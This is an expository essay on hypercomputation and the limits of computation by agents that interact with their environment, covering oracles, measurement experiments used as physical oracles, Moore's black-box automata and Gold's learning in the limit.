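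Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin later claimed a simple proof, in *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*, that interaction machines are more powerful than Turing machines. Their machines have several interacting components, each of which may do only simple computations, but which together can supposedly recognise sets of strings that no Turing machine can. Interaction between the components can't be enough for this, because if there are finitely many components, all of them ordinary programs that exchange messages in a fixed order, one Turing machine can run them all in turn. Any extra power must come from an infinite supply of components or from something outside them.

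In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, Aaronson parodied the claim that contact with the world lets an agent compute more than a Turing machine, noting that a Turing machine with a toaster attached can make toast and a plain one cannot. He also pointed out that theorists who treated Turing's model as central to their field had spent two decades studying interactive proofs, cryptographic protocols and other kinds of interaction, apparently without finding the model an obstacle.

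### Machines that someone keeps upgrading

The computer scientists Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann found a sense in which interactive systems can compute more than Turing machines. They started from an interactive Turing machine, which receives and sends symbols through a port for as long as it runs. They then considered systems that change over time, each made up of a sequence of finite machines in which every machine takes over from the one before and inherits its current state. An office computer whose owners keep replacing parts and installing software is a rough example.

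They proved that evolving systems can transform streams of input in exactly the ways that interactive Turing machines with advice can, where the advice depends on how much time has passed instead of on the length of the input. An interactive Turing machine can simulate an evolving system by taking as advice a description of the machine the system is currently using and following it. In the other direction, an interactive Turing machine can reach only finitely many configurations by any given moment, so a large enough finite machine with the advice built in can simulate it up to that moment, and then a larger one takes over.

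Advice can be uncomputable, so some evolving systems can do things that no Turing machine can. The uncomputability comes entirely from the sequence of upgrades. If a program could generate that sequence, it could also generate the advice, and an interactive Turing machine could then do the same things without being given advice. The theorem doesn't establish whether any real sequence of upgrades is uncomputable. People choose upgrades without following a known algorithm, but the resulting sequence could still be computable.

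### What the environment would have to contain

An agent's program is computable, so whether the agent can compute a new function depends on the history function q, which supplies its observations.

If q is computable, the agent can't compute any new functions, as with any computable oracle. *Superrecursive Features of Interactive Computation* contains a general form of this result: if a program could list a machine's inputs, a program could also list its outputs, even if both lists are infinite. The agent may still gain a great deal in practice, since it doesn't have to know q or spend time calculating it.

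An agent that tosses a fair coin forever and prints the results will almost certainly print an uncomputable sequence, because there are only countably many computable sequences and each has probability zero. But the agent hasn't computed a function that anyone specified. Computing a function requires producing the right values reliably, and if the agent started again, it would print a different sequence.

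Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro showed in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956) that tossing a fair coin doesn't let a machine compute more than a Turing machine can. They worked with sets that a machine can list, but the idea is easier to see with functions. Suppose a coin-tossing machine outputs the correct value of f(x) more than half the time, for every x. An ordinary machine can go through every sequence of one toss, then of two, then of three, and so on, and work out what the coin-tossing machine would do with each. For each length, it adds up the probabilities of the sequences that lead to the same output, and it stops when one total passes one half. If five of the eight sequences of three tosses lead to the output 7, the total for 7 is 5/8. All other outputs together have a probability of at most 3/8, so f(x) is 7.

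This argument works even if the chance of success is small, provided that a single endless run of tosses has that chance of giving correct values for every x. Some opening series of tosses must then raise the chance above one half, and a programmer could build that series into the ordinary machine. This machine exists even if nobody knows which series it needs, so f is computable.

The argument also works for a biased coin if the probability of heads, p, is a computable number, because the ordinary machine can weight each sequence of tosses by its probability. If p is uncomputable, the machine can't calculate these weights, and the coin becomes useful. An agent can estimate p by counting heads over many tosses, and so work out as many of p's binary digits as it likes, with as small a risk of error as it likes. De Leeuw and his colleagues proved that such a coin is exactly as helpful as an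 oracle for the digits of p. If those digits encode which programs stop, the agent can solve the halting problem. It does so slowly because the tosses are random, and each further digit takes about four times as many of them, so twenty digits take on the order of a trillion tosses.

An environment could also have an uncomputable pattern with no chance involved. One example would be a box with a keypad and a lamp. When the agent enters the number n, the lamp comes on if the n-th program stops, and stays off if it doesn't. The agent can enter numbers in any order, and no entry affects later ones, so the box is equivalent to a standard oracle for the halting problem. An agent with this box can compute functions that no Turing machine can.

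The logician Martin Davis objected to calling this a new kind of computing. His main target in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004) was a type of neural network whose connection strengths are real numbers with infinitely many digits. These networks can compute functions that no Turing machine can, but only if some of the connection strengths are uncomputable. Davis thought it unsurprising that uncomputable inputs can give uncomputable outputs. The objection applies equally to the box, the biased coin and the evolving systems.

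Davis is right that the extra power comes from the box and not from the machine. An agent with the box can answer questions that can't be entered on the keypad, such as whether a program stops on at least one input, but it does so by ordinary computation on the box's answers. The agent could still solve problems that a sealed-off computer can't. Whether such a box exists is a question about physics, and Davis's objection doesn't show that none does.

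### Is there anything uncomputable to measure?

The physicists Robert Geroch and James Hartle made this question precise in *Computability and Physical Theories* (1986). A number is computable if there is a finite program that takes any allowed error and prints a fraction within that error of the number. They call a number measurable if there is a finite set of instructions that lets a technician, given any allowed error and plenty of raw materials, carry out an experiment whose result is within that error of the number. The technician corresponds to the computer, and the instructions to the program.

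The raw materials have to be unprepared. Otherwise, someone could hand the technician a rod cut to a length that encoded the halting problem, which would be a case of Davis's objection. Under this condition, any uncomputable number the technician finds must come from the laws of nature, or at least from features of the world that are available everywhere. For example, an unstable particle might decay in one of two ways, each with an uncomputable probability. Any laboratory that could produce the particles would then have the biased coin.

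Every computable number is measurable, because the instructions for measuring it can tell the technician to build a computer and run the program. Nobody knows whether every measurable number is computable. Geroch and Hartle observed that physicists can apply the familiar theories with an algorithm, so the numbers these theories predict are computable. They found a possible exception in one approach to combining quantum mechanics with gravity. Its predictions involve a sum over possible four-dimensional shapes of spacetime, and calculating the sum requires recognising when two descriptions are of the same shape. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this for all four-dimensional shapes.

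This is only an indication that the predictions are uncomputable, since another method of calculation might avoid the problem. Geroch and Hartle also thought that physicists could still use a theory that lacks an algorithm for its predictions. A rough prediction may require only a limited number of shapes, which mathematicians could sort out by whatever means worked. A more accurate prediction would need more shapes and perhaps new ideas. Physicists could then test the theory to any given accuracy, but no single method would work for every level of accuracy. Turing had described the digits of his uncomputable sequence similarly.

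Other candidates come from mathematics. Cooper (2013), in *What Makes a Computation Unconventional?*, takes seriously the idea that natural processes are uncomputable, and mentions a computable differential equation, devised by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, that has no computable solution. The equation shows that a computable law can have uncomputable consequences, but Pour-El and Richards constructed it to make that point, and nobody has shown that a physical system obeys it. Cooper concedes that mathematics gives us few ways to identify uncomputability in the real world. Dodig Crnkovic and Giovagnoli (2012), in *Computing Nature*, cite the logician Georg Kreisel's suggestion of a collision problem related to the motion of three bodies under gravity. None of these is a measurement of an uncomputable quantity, and there is no good evidence that such a quantity exists in nature.

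### Could an agent tell?

Dodig Crnkovic and Giovagnoli also describe Florent Franchette's work on what he calls an oracle hypermachine, a device that uses information from nature to compute more than a Turing machine can. Franchette was concerned with how anyone could verify that they had one. Verification is difficult because an agent only ever has a finite record of the oracle's answers.

No finite record of a source's results can prove that the source is computable or that it is uncomputable. Suppose an agent has entered a million numbers into the box with the lamp and written down every result. An ordinary program can store those results in a table and answer "off" for every other number. This program fits the record perfectly, so the record doesn't show that the box is uncomputable. Even if all million results match a simple program, the record doesn't show that the box is computable,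 because the box may do something uncomputable from then on.

A table of past results is a poor explanation because it is as long as the record and its predictions are arbitrary. A better rival explanation is that the box runs the n-th program for T steps and turns on the lamp if the program has stopped by then. For any finite list of programs, a large enough T makes all of this box's answers correct. Such a box is computable, and it is easy to describe if T is easy to describe.

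The agent can try to rule out the time limit by asking about programs that run for a very long time before stopping. T must be at least the longest running time among programs of a given length that eventually stop, and this time increases with length faster than any computable function. If the box always answered within a second, an ordinary computer inside it would soon have to perform more steps in that second than any known physical process could. An uncomputable law might then seem a more believable explanation.

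The agent would have trouble confirming that the box was right about these programs. If the lamp comes on, the agent can confirm the answer by running the program until it stops, but only if it can wait that long. If the lamp stays off, running the program can refute the answer but never confirm it. A mathematical proof will settle some cases, but no method of proof settles them all. The agent therefore can't check most of the programs that would best distinguish a real halting oracle from one with a huge time limit.

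The agent could still have indirect evidence, such as a well-tested physical theory which implied that a box built this way solves the halting problem. That theory would also rest on a finite number of observations, but so does every law of nature, and scientists don't usually refuse to believe a law because it covers cases they haven't examined. The evidence would be weaker than usual, because the cases that make this theory special are so hard to check.

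For practical purposes, the agent may not need to know. If the box is right, plans based on its answers will work even if the agent can't explain them. In a finite lifetime the agent will ask only finitely many questions. Some ordinary program could have answered them all correctly, but the agent doesn't have that program and has no general way to find it.

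## How much of a physical quantity can an agent read by experiment?

In Geroch and Hartle's definition of a measurable number, a technician follows written instructions. Edwin Beggs, José Félix Costa and John Tucker replaced the technician with a Turing machine. The machine chooses an experiment, runs it, and uses the outcome to decide what to do next. The experiment serves as the machine's oracle, and they call it a physical oracle.

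In 2008, Beggs, Costa and colleagues introduced machines that use a physical experiment as an oracle, in *Computational complexity with experiments as oracles*. In *Limits to measurement in experiments governed by algorithms*, Beggs, Costa and Tucker (2018) then asked what an experiment lets such a machine compute and how much the machine can find out about the quantity it is measuring. (A journal first published that paper in 2010, before most of the other work below.) Both answers depend mainly on time. A textbook oracle answers every query in one step, but an experiment can take much longer over some queries than over others.

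### The collider

The main example in *Limits to measurement* is an experiment that measures a mass. A particle of unknown mass μ, between 0 and 1 kilogram, lies at rest on a line. The machine fires a test particle of mass m at it, at a speed u of about one metre per second. The test particle bounces back if it is lighter than the unknown particle and carries on forwards if it is heavier. A flag stands one metre away on each side, and the experiment ends when the test particle passes one of them.

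The direction shows which mass is larger, and the wait depends on how close the two masses are. Let v be the test particle's velocity after the collision and w the other particle's. The collision conserves both momentum and kinetic energy, so

m·u = m·v + μ·w

½m·u² = ½m·v² + ½μ·w²

Solving these equations for v gives

v = u(m − μ)/(m + μ)

The test particle has one metre to travel at this speed, so the wait is

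t = (m + μ)/(u·|m − μ|)

The wait therefore grows as one over the difference between the masses. If the masses are equal, the test particle stops and never reaches a flag. An agent using the collider can't confirm that two masses are equal, because a particle that hasn't arrived yet may be standing still or just very slow.

For this reason the machine needs a time limit. The rules for setting up an experiment, waiting for it and reading the outcome are called a protocol, and the collider's protocol works like this:

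1. The machine writes the test mass on its query tape as a binary fraction and enters a special state that fires the particle.
2. It counts off a number of steps T, which depends on how many digits it has written.
3. It then enters one of three states, for "the test mass is lighter", "the test mass is heavier" or "out of time".

The machine can extend the wait by adding zeros to the end of the query. Binary 0.1 and 0.1000 represent the same mass, but the second gets more time because it has more digits.

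### Reading a mass of 0.3

The obvious way to find μ is bisection, which means always testing the midpoint of the range that remains. Each collision halves the range and yields one binary digit, which is 1 if the test particle bounces back and 0 if it carries on. For an unknown mass of 0.3 and a speed of exactly one metre per second, the first six collisions go as follows:

| Test mass | Direction | Wait in seconds | Digit | Remaining range |
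|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | forwards | 4 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | back | 11 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | forwards | 9 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | forwards | 49 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 0.28125 | back | 31 | 1 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |
| 0.296875 | back | 191 | 1 | 0.296875 to 0.3125 |

After about five minutes the agent knows that the mass begins 0.010011 in binary. The waits vary because some midpoints happen to fall closer to 0.3 than others, but overall they increase steeply. The n-th test mass is the midpoint of a range of width 2/2ⁿ, so it differs from μ by at most 1/2ⁿ. Once m is close to 0.3, m + μ is about 0.6, and the wait is at least about 0.6 × 2ⁿ seconds. The twentieth digit therefore takes at least a week, the thirtieth at least twenty years, and the sixtieth longer than the present age of the universe.

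A cleverer choice of test masses wouldn't avoid the long waits. To know the first n digits, an agent must know which range of width 1/2ⁿ contains μ. It can learn this from the directions of the particles only by firing one test mass from the lower part of that range and one from the upper part, and both will be within 1/2ⁿ of μ. Better equipment helps only a little. Doubling the speed of the test particle halves every wait, so the agent can read one more digit in the same time.

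Timing the particle seems to be a short cut to finding μ, but the result is only as accurate as the measurements of time, speed and distance. For example, a test mass of 0.5 gives a wait of 4 seconds, and from those two numbers we can calculate that μ is 0.3. The collider doesn't need such accurate measurements because it uses only the particle's direction. Beggs and colleagues let the speed vary by up to a tenth, and the exact position of the flags doesn't matter either.

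### Three classes of problem

The number of steps a polynomial-time machine takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the problems that a Turing machine can decide within such a limit. If the collider needs about 2ᵏ seconds for k digits, then it gives about 2 log₂ n digits in n² seconds. For an input of length 1,000, that is roughly twenty digits in a million seconds.

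Beggs and colleagues describe what a machine gains from these digits by comparing them with advice, the string that depends only on the length of the input. They use three classes:

- P/poly contains the problems that a machine can decide in polynomial time with advice whose length is also at most polynomial in n.
- P/log* allows far less advice, at most a constant multiple of log n digits (plus a constant). The advice must also be cumulative. Advice for longer inputs begins with the advice for shorter ones, and it works for all the shorter inputs too.
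- BPP//log* has the same advice as P/log*, but the machine may toss coins and may sometimes be wrong, provided that its chance of error on every input stays below some fixed limit under one half. It can make errors as rare as it likes by repeating the computation and taking a majority vote.

All three classes contain uncomputable problems. The halting problem for rows of marks, from the first section, needs only one bit of advice per length, so it is in P/poly. We can construct an uncomputable problem in P/log* by making the inputs much longer. Let the answer for a row of 2ᵏ marks be "yes" if the k-th program stops, and let the answer for every other row be "no". For inputs of up to n marks, the advice needs only one bit for each of the first log₂ n programs, and the advice for longer inputs adds bits at the end.

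### Coding advice in a mass

Someone can prepare the unknown particle so that the binary digits of its mass encode all the advice for a problem in P/log*. The code replaces each 0 of the advice with 100 and each 1 with 010. For instance, the advice 101 becomes 010100010, and a mass with these first digits after the binary point is about 0.317 kilograms. A third triple, 001, marks the end of the advice for inputs of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the machine can detect where to stop reading.

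The triples limit how long the machine must wait. With ordinary binary digits, μ could lie so close to a test mass that their collision would take extremely long. The code never produces more than a few 0s or 1s in a row, so μ always differs from a test mass of k digits by more than 1/2ᵏ⁺⁵. This sets a limit, known in advance, on each wait. For an input of length n, the machine needs a number of digits proportional to log n, and reading them takes time proportional to some fixed power of n. It can then use these digits as advice. A machine with a suitable mass can therefore decide every problem in P/log* in polynomial time.

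The code is also why the advice has to be cumulative. A mass has only one sequence of digits, and the machine has to read it from the start. If the advice for each length were an unrelated string, the mass would have to contain all these strings one after another. The machine would then have to read around n log n digits instead of log n, which it could not do in polynomial time.

"Polynomial time" can be misleading here because it is measured relative to the length of the question, and the questions in the example with long rows of marks are very long. Each program takes up six digits of the mass, three for its bit of advice and three for the marker that follows, so settling one more program takes about 64 times as long. The question about the twentieth program is a row of about a million marks, and the number of seconds needed to answer it is around the sixth power of that, which is more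 than a billion billion billion years.

### Does precision matter?

So far, we have assumed that the machine can set the test mass exactly. Beggs and colleagues consider three levels of precision. With infinite precision, the test mass is exactly the value the machine specifies. With unbounded precision, there is always some error, but the machine can make it arbitrarily small. With fixed precision, the error cannot be reduced below a certain amount.

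They compare the collider with their earlier scatter machine, in which a cannon fires particles at a sharp wedge. The unknown quantity is the position of the wedge's point. A particle that hits one side of the wedge goes into one box, and a particle that hits the other side goes into the other, so the machine can again use bisection. But every shot takes the same few seconds, however close it comes to the point. In polynomial time the scatter machine can therefore read a polynomial number of digits. With these experiments as oracles, Turing machines can decide at least the following classes in polynomial time:

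| Precision | Scatter machine | Collider |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | P/poly | P/log* |
| Unbounded | P/poly | P/log* |
| Fixed | BPP//log* | BPP//log* |

Infinite and unbounded precision give the same result because the advice is coded so that μ is never within 1/2ⁿ⁺⁵ of an n-digit test mass. An error half that size therefore can't change the particle's direction.

Fixed precision limits how many digits an agent can read from a single collision, but, surprisingly, repetition removes that limit. Suppose a test mass that should weigh 0.5 is equally likely to weigh anything between 0.4 and 0.6, and the unknown mass is 0.52. Then 60 per cent of the test particles are lighter than the unknown one and bounce back. (The machine can count a timeout as half a bounce, because a particle that times out is about as likely to be slightly too heavy as slightly too light.) By counting the bounces in 10,000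 shots, the agent can usually find the mass to within about 0.001, although each test mass may be off by as much as 0.1.

This is the method of the agent with the biased coin, and each further digit again takes about four times as many trials. In polynomial time the machine still gets a number of digits proportional to log n, so it can read uncomputable advice. The errors also help by giving the machine random coin tosses, which is why the collider's class appears to grow from P/log* to BPP//log* when its precision gets worse. Whether it really grows is an open question, since nobody knows whether coin tosses let a machine decide more problems in polynomial time.

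The method depends on knowing the distribution of the errors. If the test masses actually ranged from 0.401 to 0.601, the agent would put the unknown mass at 0.519 instead of 0.52, and more shots would only make it more confident of the wrong number. Each further digit requires more exact knowledge of this distribution, which the model assumes the agent has.

*Classifying the computational power of stochastic physical oracles* (Beggs, Cortez and colleagues, 2018) extends the fixed-precision result to experiments that are themselves random. In one example, a machine watches a single radioactive atom for a fixed time and records whether it decays. It repeats this with many atoms and estimates the half-life from the proportion that decayed. The machine makes no choices in setting up these experiments, and each gives only a yes or a no. The paper proves that a machine with any oracle satisfying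 a short list of conditions like these can decide exactly the problems in BPP//log* in polynomial time, if the hidden quantity can have any value in its range.

### Masses that the collider cannot read

Beggs and colleagues show that, even without a limit on the total time, whether an agent can read as many digits of a mass as it likes depends on the mass. They call a mass measurable if some Turing machine can, for every n, print its first n digits within a time limit computable from n, without any collision running out of time.

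Almost every mass is measurable in this sense. To find r digits, a machine can fire every test mass that is a multiple of 1/2ʳ and wait long enough each time to detect any difference greater than 1/2²ʳ⁺¹. This fails only if μ lies within that distance of a test mass, and the intervals where it fails cover at most 1/2ʳ of the whole range. With r = 10, the machine fires 1,025 test masses and fails for fewer than one mass in a thousand. A machine can make its total chance of ever failing, over all n, arbitrarily small by using a finer grid than it needs. A mass chosen at random is therefore measurable with probability one. Fractions such as 3/10 are also measurable, and so is the square root of one half.

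The exceptions are masses that lie too close to a test mass. The simplest are fractions such as 1/4, because bisection reaches a test mass equal to the fraction and the particle then never arrives. Others have a very long run of 0s or 1s in their binary digits. If a mass begins 0.01 in binary and then has forty 0s before the next 1, it is slightly more than 1/4, and the second collision takes about 70,000 years or more. The agent can still read this mass if it allows for such a wait. Apart from fractions like 1/4, a mass is measurable exactly when some computable function limits the length of each run.

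Beggs and colleagues use the busy beaver function to build masses that break every such limit. Its value at n is the largest number that any Turing machine with n states can print before stopping, if it starts with the input 0. This function eventually overtakes every computable function. If a program could calculate, for every n, a number larger than the function's value at n, a fairly small machine could run that program and print a number larger than the maximum for machines of its size, which is impossible.

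Suppose the digits of a mass alternate between runs of 1s and runs of 0s, and the k-th run is as long as the k-th busy beaver number. Whatever computable time limit the agent uses, some run will be too long, so the agent will run out of time after reading finitely many digits. The same argument works if any of the runs are one digit longer. Each run can therefore have either of two lengths, so there are uncountably many such masses, although a mass chosen at random has probability zero of being one of them.

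Bisection is a universal procedure, meaning that it can measure any mass that some procedure can measure, given a suitable time limit. But no single time limit suits every measurable mass, and the agent has no general way to find out which one it needs. It also can't find out whether the mass μ is measurable. After any finite number of collisions it knows only that μ lies in some range, and every range, however narrow, contains both measurable and unmeasurable masses.

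Beggs and colleagues go too far when they take these results as a challenge to the assumption that in classical physics the error in a measurement can be as small as we like. Their definition requires exact digits and counts one timeout as failure. Suppose the mass is exactly 0.25, or larger by far less than any clock could reveal. The test with 0.25 will time out, but the agent can then fire test masses of 0.2499 and 0.2501. Each collision takes about 5,000 seconds, and together they show that the mass is between the two values. The agent then knows the mass to within 0.0001 but still doesn't know its second binary digit, because in binary, numbers just below 0.25 begin 0.00111 and numbers just above it begin 0.01000.

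The same approach works for any mass and any allowed error, since only test masses very close to μ can time out. Geroch and Hartle's definition requires only a result within the allowed error, not correct digits, so by that definition the collider can measure every mass. The remaining limit is that the error multiplied by the waiting time can't fall below a certain value, which depends on the particle's speed and the distance to the flags. Beggs and colleagues compare this to the uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics. What an agent can learn in a reasonable time therefore depends partly on which question it chooses. It may be unable to determine whether the second digit is a 1, even when it could measure the mass to within 0.0001 by the end of the day.

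### Do all experiments take exponential time?

Beggs and colleagues looked at standard ways of measuring distance, mass, electrical resistance, temperature and several other quantities. In each case, the time needed grew exponentially with the number of digits. They conjectured that this is true of every experiment in a "realistic" physical theory.

In their own scatter machine, an apparent counterexample, all shots take the same time only because the wedge is perfectly sharp. If the tip is even slightly rounded, the surface there is nearly flat, and a particle that lands close to the middle bounces almost straight back, drifting sideways so slowly that it takes a long time to reach either box. De Brito, Costa and Poças (2022) use this rounded version in *The Power of Machines That Control Experiments*. For a tip shaped like the end of an egg, the wait grows as one over the distance from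 the centre, just as in the collider. They showed that if the machine can set the cannon exactly and its time limits grow exponentially, it can decide the problems in P/log*, and no others, in polynomial time. The scatter machine's advantage in the table above therefore came entirely from the sharp point.

In *An Analogue-Digital Church-Turing Thesis*, Beggs, Costa and colleagues (2014) restated the conjecture and built on it the larger thesis that no device combining a digital computer with continuous physical quantities can do more in polynomial time than BPP//log*. They aimed it partly at the neural networks with real-valued connection strengths that Davis had criticised. Hava Siegelmann had shown that such networks can reach P/poly. They can because their artificial neurons respond in straight-line segments with sharp corners, which lets the network extract each new digit in constant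 time. According to De Brito and colleagues, neurons with a smooth response would need exponential time, so the corners play the same role as the point of the wedge.

The 2014 paper also shows that the original conjecture needs careful wording. *Limits to measurement* used an experiment that halves the error without doubling the time as an example of what the conjecture would rule out. But Beggs and colleagues describe a balance in which the wait grows as one over the square root of the difference between the masses, so halving the error multiplies the time by only about 1.4. Over twenty binary digits, the balance's wait grows about a thousandfold, while the collider's grows about a millionfold. Both grow exponentially with the number of digits, so the conjecture survives, but the slower rate can make a great difference in practice.

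A harder problem is defining "realistic" or "reasonable". A defender of the conjecture could always call a fast experiment unrealistic. Whyman (2016), in *Physical Computation, P/poly and P/log*, remarks that Beggs and his colleagues never formally defined the devices that their thesis covers, and proposes a definition for systems without errors. One of his examples stores a number between 0 and 1, and its only operation doubles the number and drops the whole part. The machine checks whether the number is at least one half, which gives the first binary digit, then doubles it and checks again for the next. It reads n digits in about n steps. Whyman considers a class of systems with operations like this physically reasonable, and he proves that they reach P/poly. He has to add a further restriction to bring the result down to P/log*.

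Doubling magnifies small differences, but it magnifies errors just as quickly. If the apparatus is off by one part in a million at the start, the error will be as large as the number itself after about twenty doublings. So the example shows that the conjecture can't follow from classical mechanics alone if operations can be perfectly accurate, but it doesn't provide a way to read unlimited digits with real equipment.

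Other models also differ on how long a measurement takes. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (Bournez and Pouly, 2018) notes that work on quantum computers sometimes assumes that a measurement takes a single step, while most models of computing with continuous quantities don't allow this. The exponential wait is well supported for the experiments that Beggs, Costa and their colleagues have analysed, but it is still a conjecture as a law about all experiments.

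### Advice from a clock

The uncomputable information can be in the experiment's time limits instead of the quantity that the machine measures. De Brito and colleagues put the tip of the rounded wedge at exactly one half, a known position, and let an outside clock set the time limits. For the k-th question, the clock stops the experiment after 2k + 1 steps if the k-th program halts and after 2k steps if it doesn't. The machine aims the cannon so that the particle will arrive between these two moments. For k = 100, it fires at about 0.505, and the particle takes about 200.5 steps. The program halts if and only if the particle arrives before the clock stops the experiment.

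With a clock like this, the machine can reach P/poly. If the machine has to count off the time limits itself, the same experiment gives it no power beyond P. So an agent that learns something uncomputable from an experiment can't assume that the information came from the object it measured, since it may have come from the timing.

### Is there any advice in real matter?

Nobody has prepared a mass that encodes the halting problem, and Davis's objection applies to any such mass, since the machine reads out only what someone put in. Real objects also consist of atoms, so their masses don't have endless digits. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) adds that the thesis has yet to take account of thermal jitter and quantum uncertainty, and that the advice would still have to get into the device somehow.

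Beggs and colleagues reply that their experiments are idealised best cases, and that more realism would only make the results worse. In the 2014 paper they also argue that critics hold a theoretical experiment to a stricter standard than a theoretical computer, since computer scientists don't reject the Turing machine even though nobody can build its unlimited tape.

Idealizing the collider strengthens the case for these limits, because if a perfect collider takes twenty years to read the thirtieth binary digit, a real one won't be faster. Time also limits the measurement long before the atomic structure of matter does. A kilogram of hydrogen contains about 6 × 10²⁶ atoms, so the mass of a single atom shows up at around the 89th binary digit, and the collider would need more than ten billion billion years to read that digit.

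The defence works less well for the claim that an experiment lets a machine decide uncomputable problems. A computation that stops uses only a finite amount of tape, and anyone can add blank squares if it needs more, without knowing anything about the problem. A computation with the collider also uses only finitely many digits of the mass, but any further digits it needs must be correct, and no program can supply them.

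## Can an agent work out what produces the answers?

An agent that uses the collider knows how the experiment works and only has to find one number. Usually an agent knows much less about the source of its observations. The simplest version of this problem is a sealed box with a few buttons and a lamp. The agent can press the buttons and watch the lamp but can't look inside.

The mathematician Edward Moore studied boxes like this in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have finitely many internal states. The current state determines whether the lamp is on and, together with the button, determines the next state. An agent may want to know which state a box started in or, if it doesn't have the box's table of rules, what the table is.

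### When one question destroys the evidence for another

Moore's main example has four states, two buttons and a lamp that is on in only one state:

| State | Lamp | Next state after left button | Next state after right button |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

Suppose an agent has this table, sees that the lamp is off, and wants to know whether the box is in A, B or C. If it presses the left button and the lamp stays off, the box began in B. If the lamp comes on, the box began in A or C, but it is now in D either way, so no later press can show which. If the agent presses the right button instead and the lamp comes on, the box began in C. If the lamp stays off, the box began in A or B and is now in C either way.

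So if the box began in A, no experiment can show that it did. Yet for any two states, some experiment can tell them apart. The left button separates A from B, and the right button separates A from C. But the agent can't do both experiments from the same starting point. Calude and Calude (2002), in *Automata*, compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, with the two questions about the starting state replacing those about a particle's position and velocity.

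They also describe a milder case, in which the lamp is on in C instead of D. Every starting state then has an experiment that would identify it, but no single experiment identifies them all. For instance, pressing left and then right shows whether the box began in A but merges B and D. So the agent can find the starting state only if it happens to choose the right experiment first.

Calude and Calude point out a limit to the comparison with quantum mechanics. Someone could open Moore's box and find that it had been in a definite state all along. In quantum mechanics, a theorem by Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker shows that a similar assumption about hidden states leads to a contradiction.

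A second box in the same state would remove the difficulty, because the agent could press left on one and right on the other. A reset would do the same. The physicist Svozil, in *Finite automata models of quantized systems*, considers a reversible box, which the agent could run backwards after each experiment. This works if the agent can keep a note of the result, but if the notes are part of the same reversible system, returning the box to its starting state also erases them.

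For many purposes the agent doesn't need to know where the box began. After one press of the left button, it knows that the box is now in D if the lamp came on, or in A if the lamp stayed off. It can then predict the result of every later press. The lost information matters more for reconstructing the past than for deciding what to do next.

### Every record fits some other machine

An agent without the table has to infer it from what the lamp does. Moore proved that no finite set of experiments can establish the table for certain, because some other machine would give the same results in all of them and behave differently in an experiment the agent hasn't tried. If the longest experiment had 1,000 presses, for example, the other machine could count presses, behave exactly like the real box for the first 1,000, and then leave its lamp on for ever. Experimenting on many copies of the box doesn't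 help, because each copy could contain the same counter.

A machine with a counter needs more than 1,000 states, so an agent that knows the box has only a few states can rule one out. Suppose the box has at most four states, and the lamp is off at the start and stays off through three presses of the left button. The box has then either repeated a state or been through all four with the lamp off. Either way, the lamp will stay off as long as the agent keeps pressing that button.

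There are only about a million tables with four states, two buttons and one lamp (4⁸ × 2⁴ = 2²⁰). If the agent can reset the box, it can identify how the box behaves by trying every sequence of six presses, which takes 64 runs. This is enough because two machines with at most four states each that agree on all of those sequences also agree on every longer one. Without a reset, the agent can still eliminate every wrong table if the box can get from any state to any other. Otherwise, the box may leave some state for good before the agent has learned what the box does in that state.

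Prediction is easier than identification. The agent can keep a list of all the tables that fit its record so far and predict the lamp by majority vote. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the list, so the agent will make at most 20 mistakes however long it presses buttons. It doesn't need a reset to do this.

Both methods depend on knowing that the box has at most four states, which the agent can't learn from its record. It has to get that limit from something else it knows about the box, such as how big it is or who made it. Both methods also become impractical as the limit grows. For a box with up to twenty states, the agent would have to try every sequence of 38 presses, about 275 billion of them.

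### Guessing until the guess is right

E. Mark Gold proposed a weaker standard in the 1960s that doesn't require the learner to know when it has finished. The learner receives the values of an unknown function f one at a time, f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, and after each value it guesses a program for f. It identifies f in the limit if its guess eventually stops changing and the final guess is correct. Soare's maze robot, which repeatedly corrects its map, has the same kind of goal.

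By this standard, an agent with a reset can learn any of Moore's machines without knowing how many states it has. The agent lists all the machines in order of size and always guesses the smallest one that fits the record. Only finitely many machines come before the first correct one, and if the agent works through all sequences of presses, each of them will eventually make a wrong prediction and be eliminated. This doesn't contradict Moore's theorem, because although the agent ends up with a correct table, it can never rule out a machine with a counter that hasn't run out yet.

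The method works for any class of functions that a program can list, provided that every program on the list always stops. The class of all computable functions doesn't meet this condition, because any list that a program can produce either misses some computable functions or includes programs that don't always stop. A list of all programs, for example, includes some that run forever on some input, and a learner testing one of them against the record might wait forever.

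A different method might avoid this problem, but Gold showed that none does. No computable learner identifies every computable sequence in the limit, even if the sequences contain only 0s and 1s. To see why, suppose that some learner did. We could construct a sequence that defeats it as follows:

1. Take the finite sequence s constructed so far (at the start, s is empty) and note the learner's current guess.
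2. Consider s followed by 0s for ever and s followed by 1s for ever. Both are computable, so the learner must end up with a correct guess for each. No program is correct for both, so the learner has to change its guess on at least one of them.
3. Show the learner s followed by one 0, then s followed by one 1, then by two 0s, two 1s, and so on, until its guess changes. Add those digits to s and return to step 1.

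The search in step 3 always succeeds, so a program can carry out the whole procedure, and the infinite sequence it produces is computable. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often on this sequence, so it doesn't identify the sequence.

### How much does the environment have to compute?

The program that generates the sequence that defeats the learner has to run the learner repeatedly to find the next digits, and there is no limit fixed in advance on how long that will take. An environment with limited computing time can't always produce such a sequence.

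Suppose the agent knows that the environment produces its n-th digit in at most n² steps. It can list all programs, stop any that goes over the limit, and guess the first that fits the digits seen so far. No test runs forever, so the agent will identify the sequence in the limit. The same is true for any known computable time limit. The agent needs more time than the environment because it has to test many programs, but it can fall behind and still eventually settle on the right guess.

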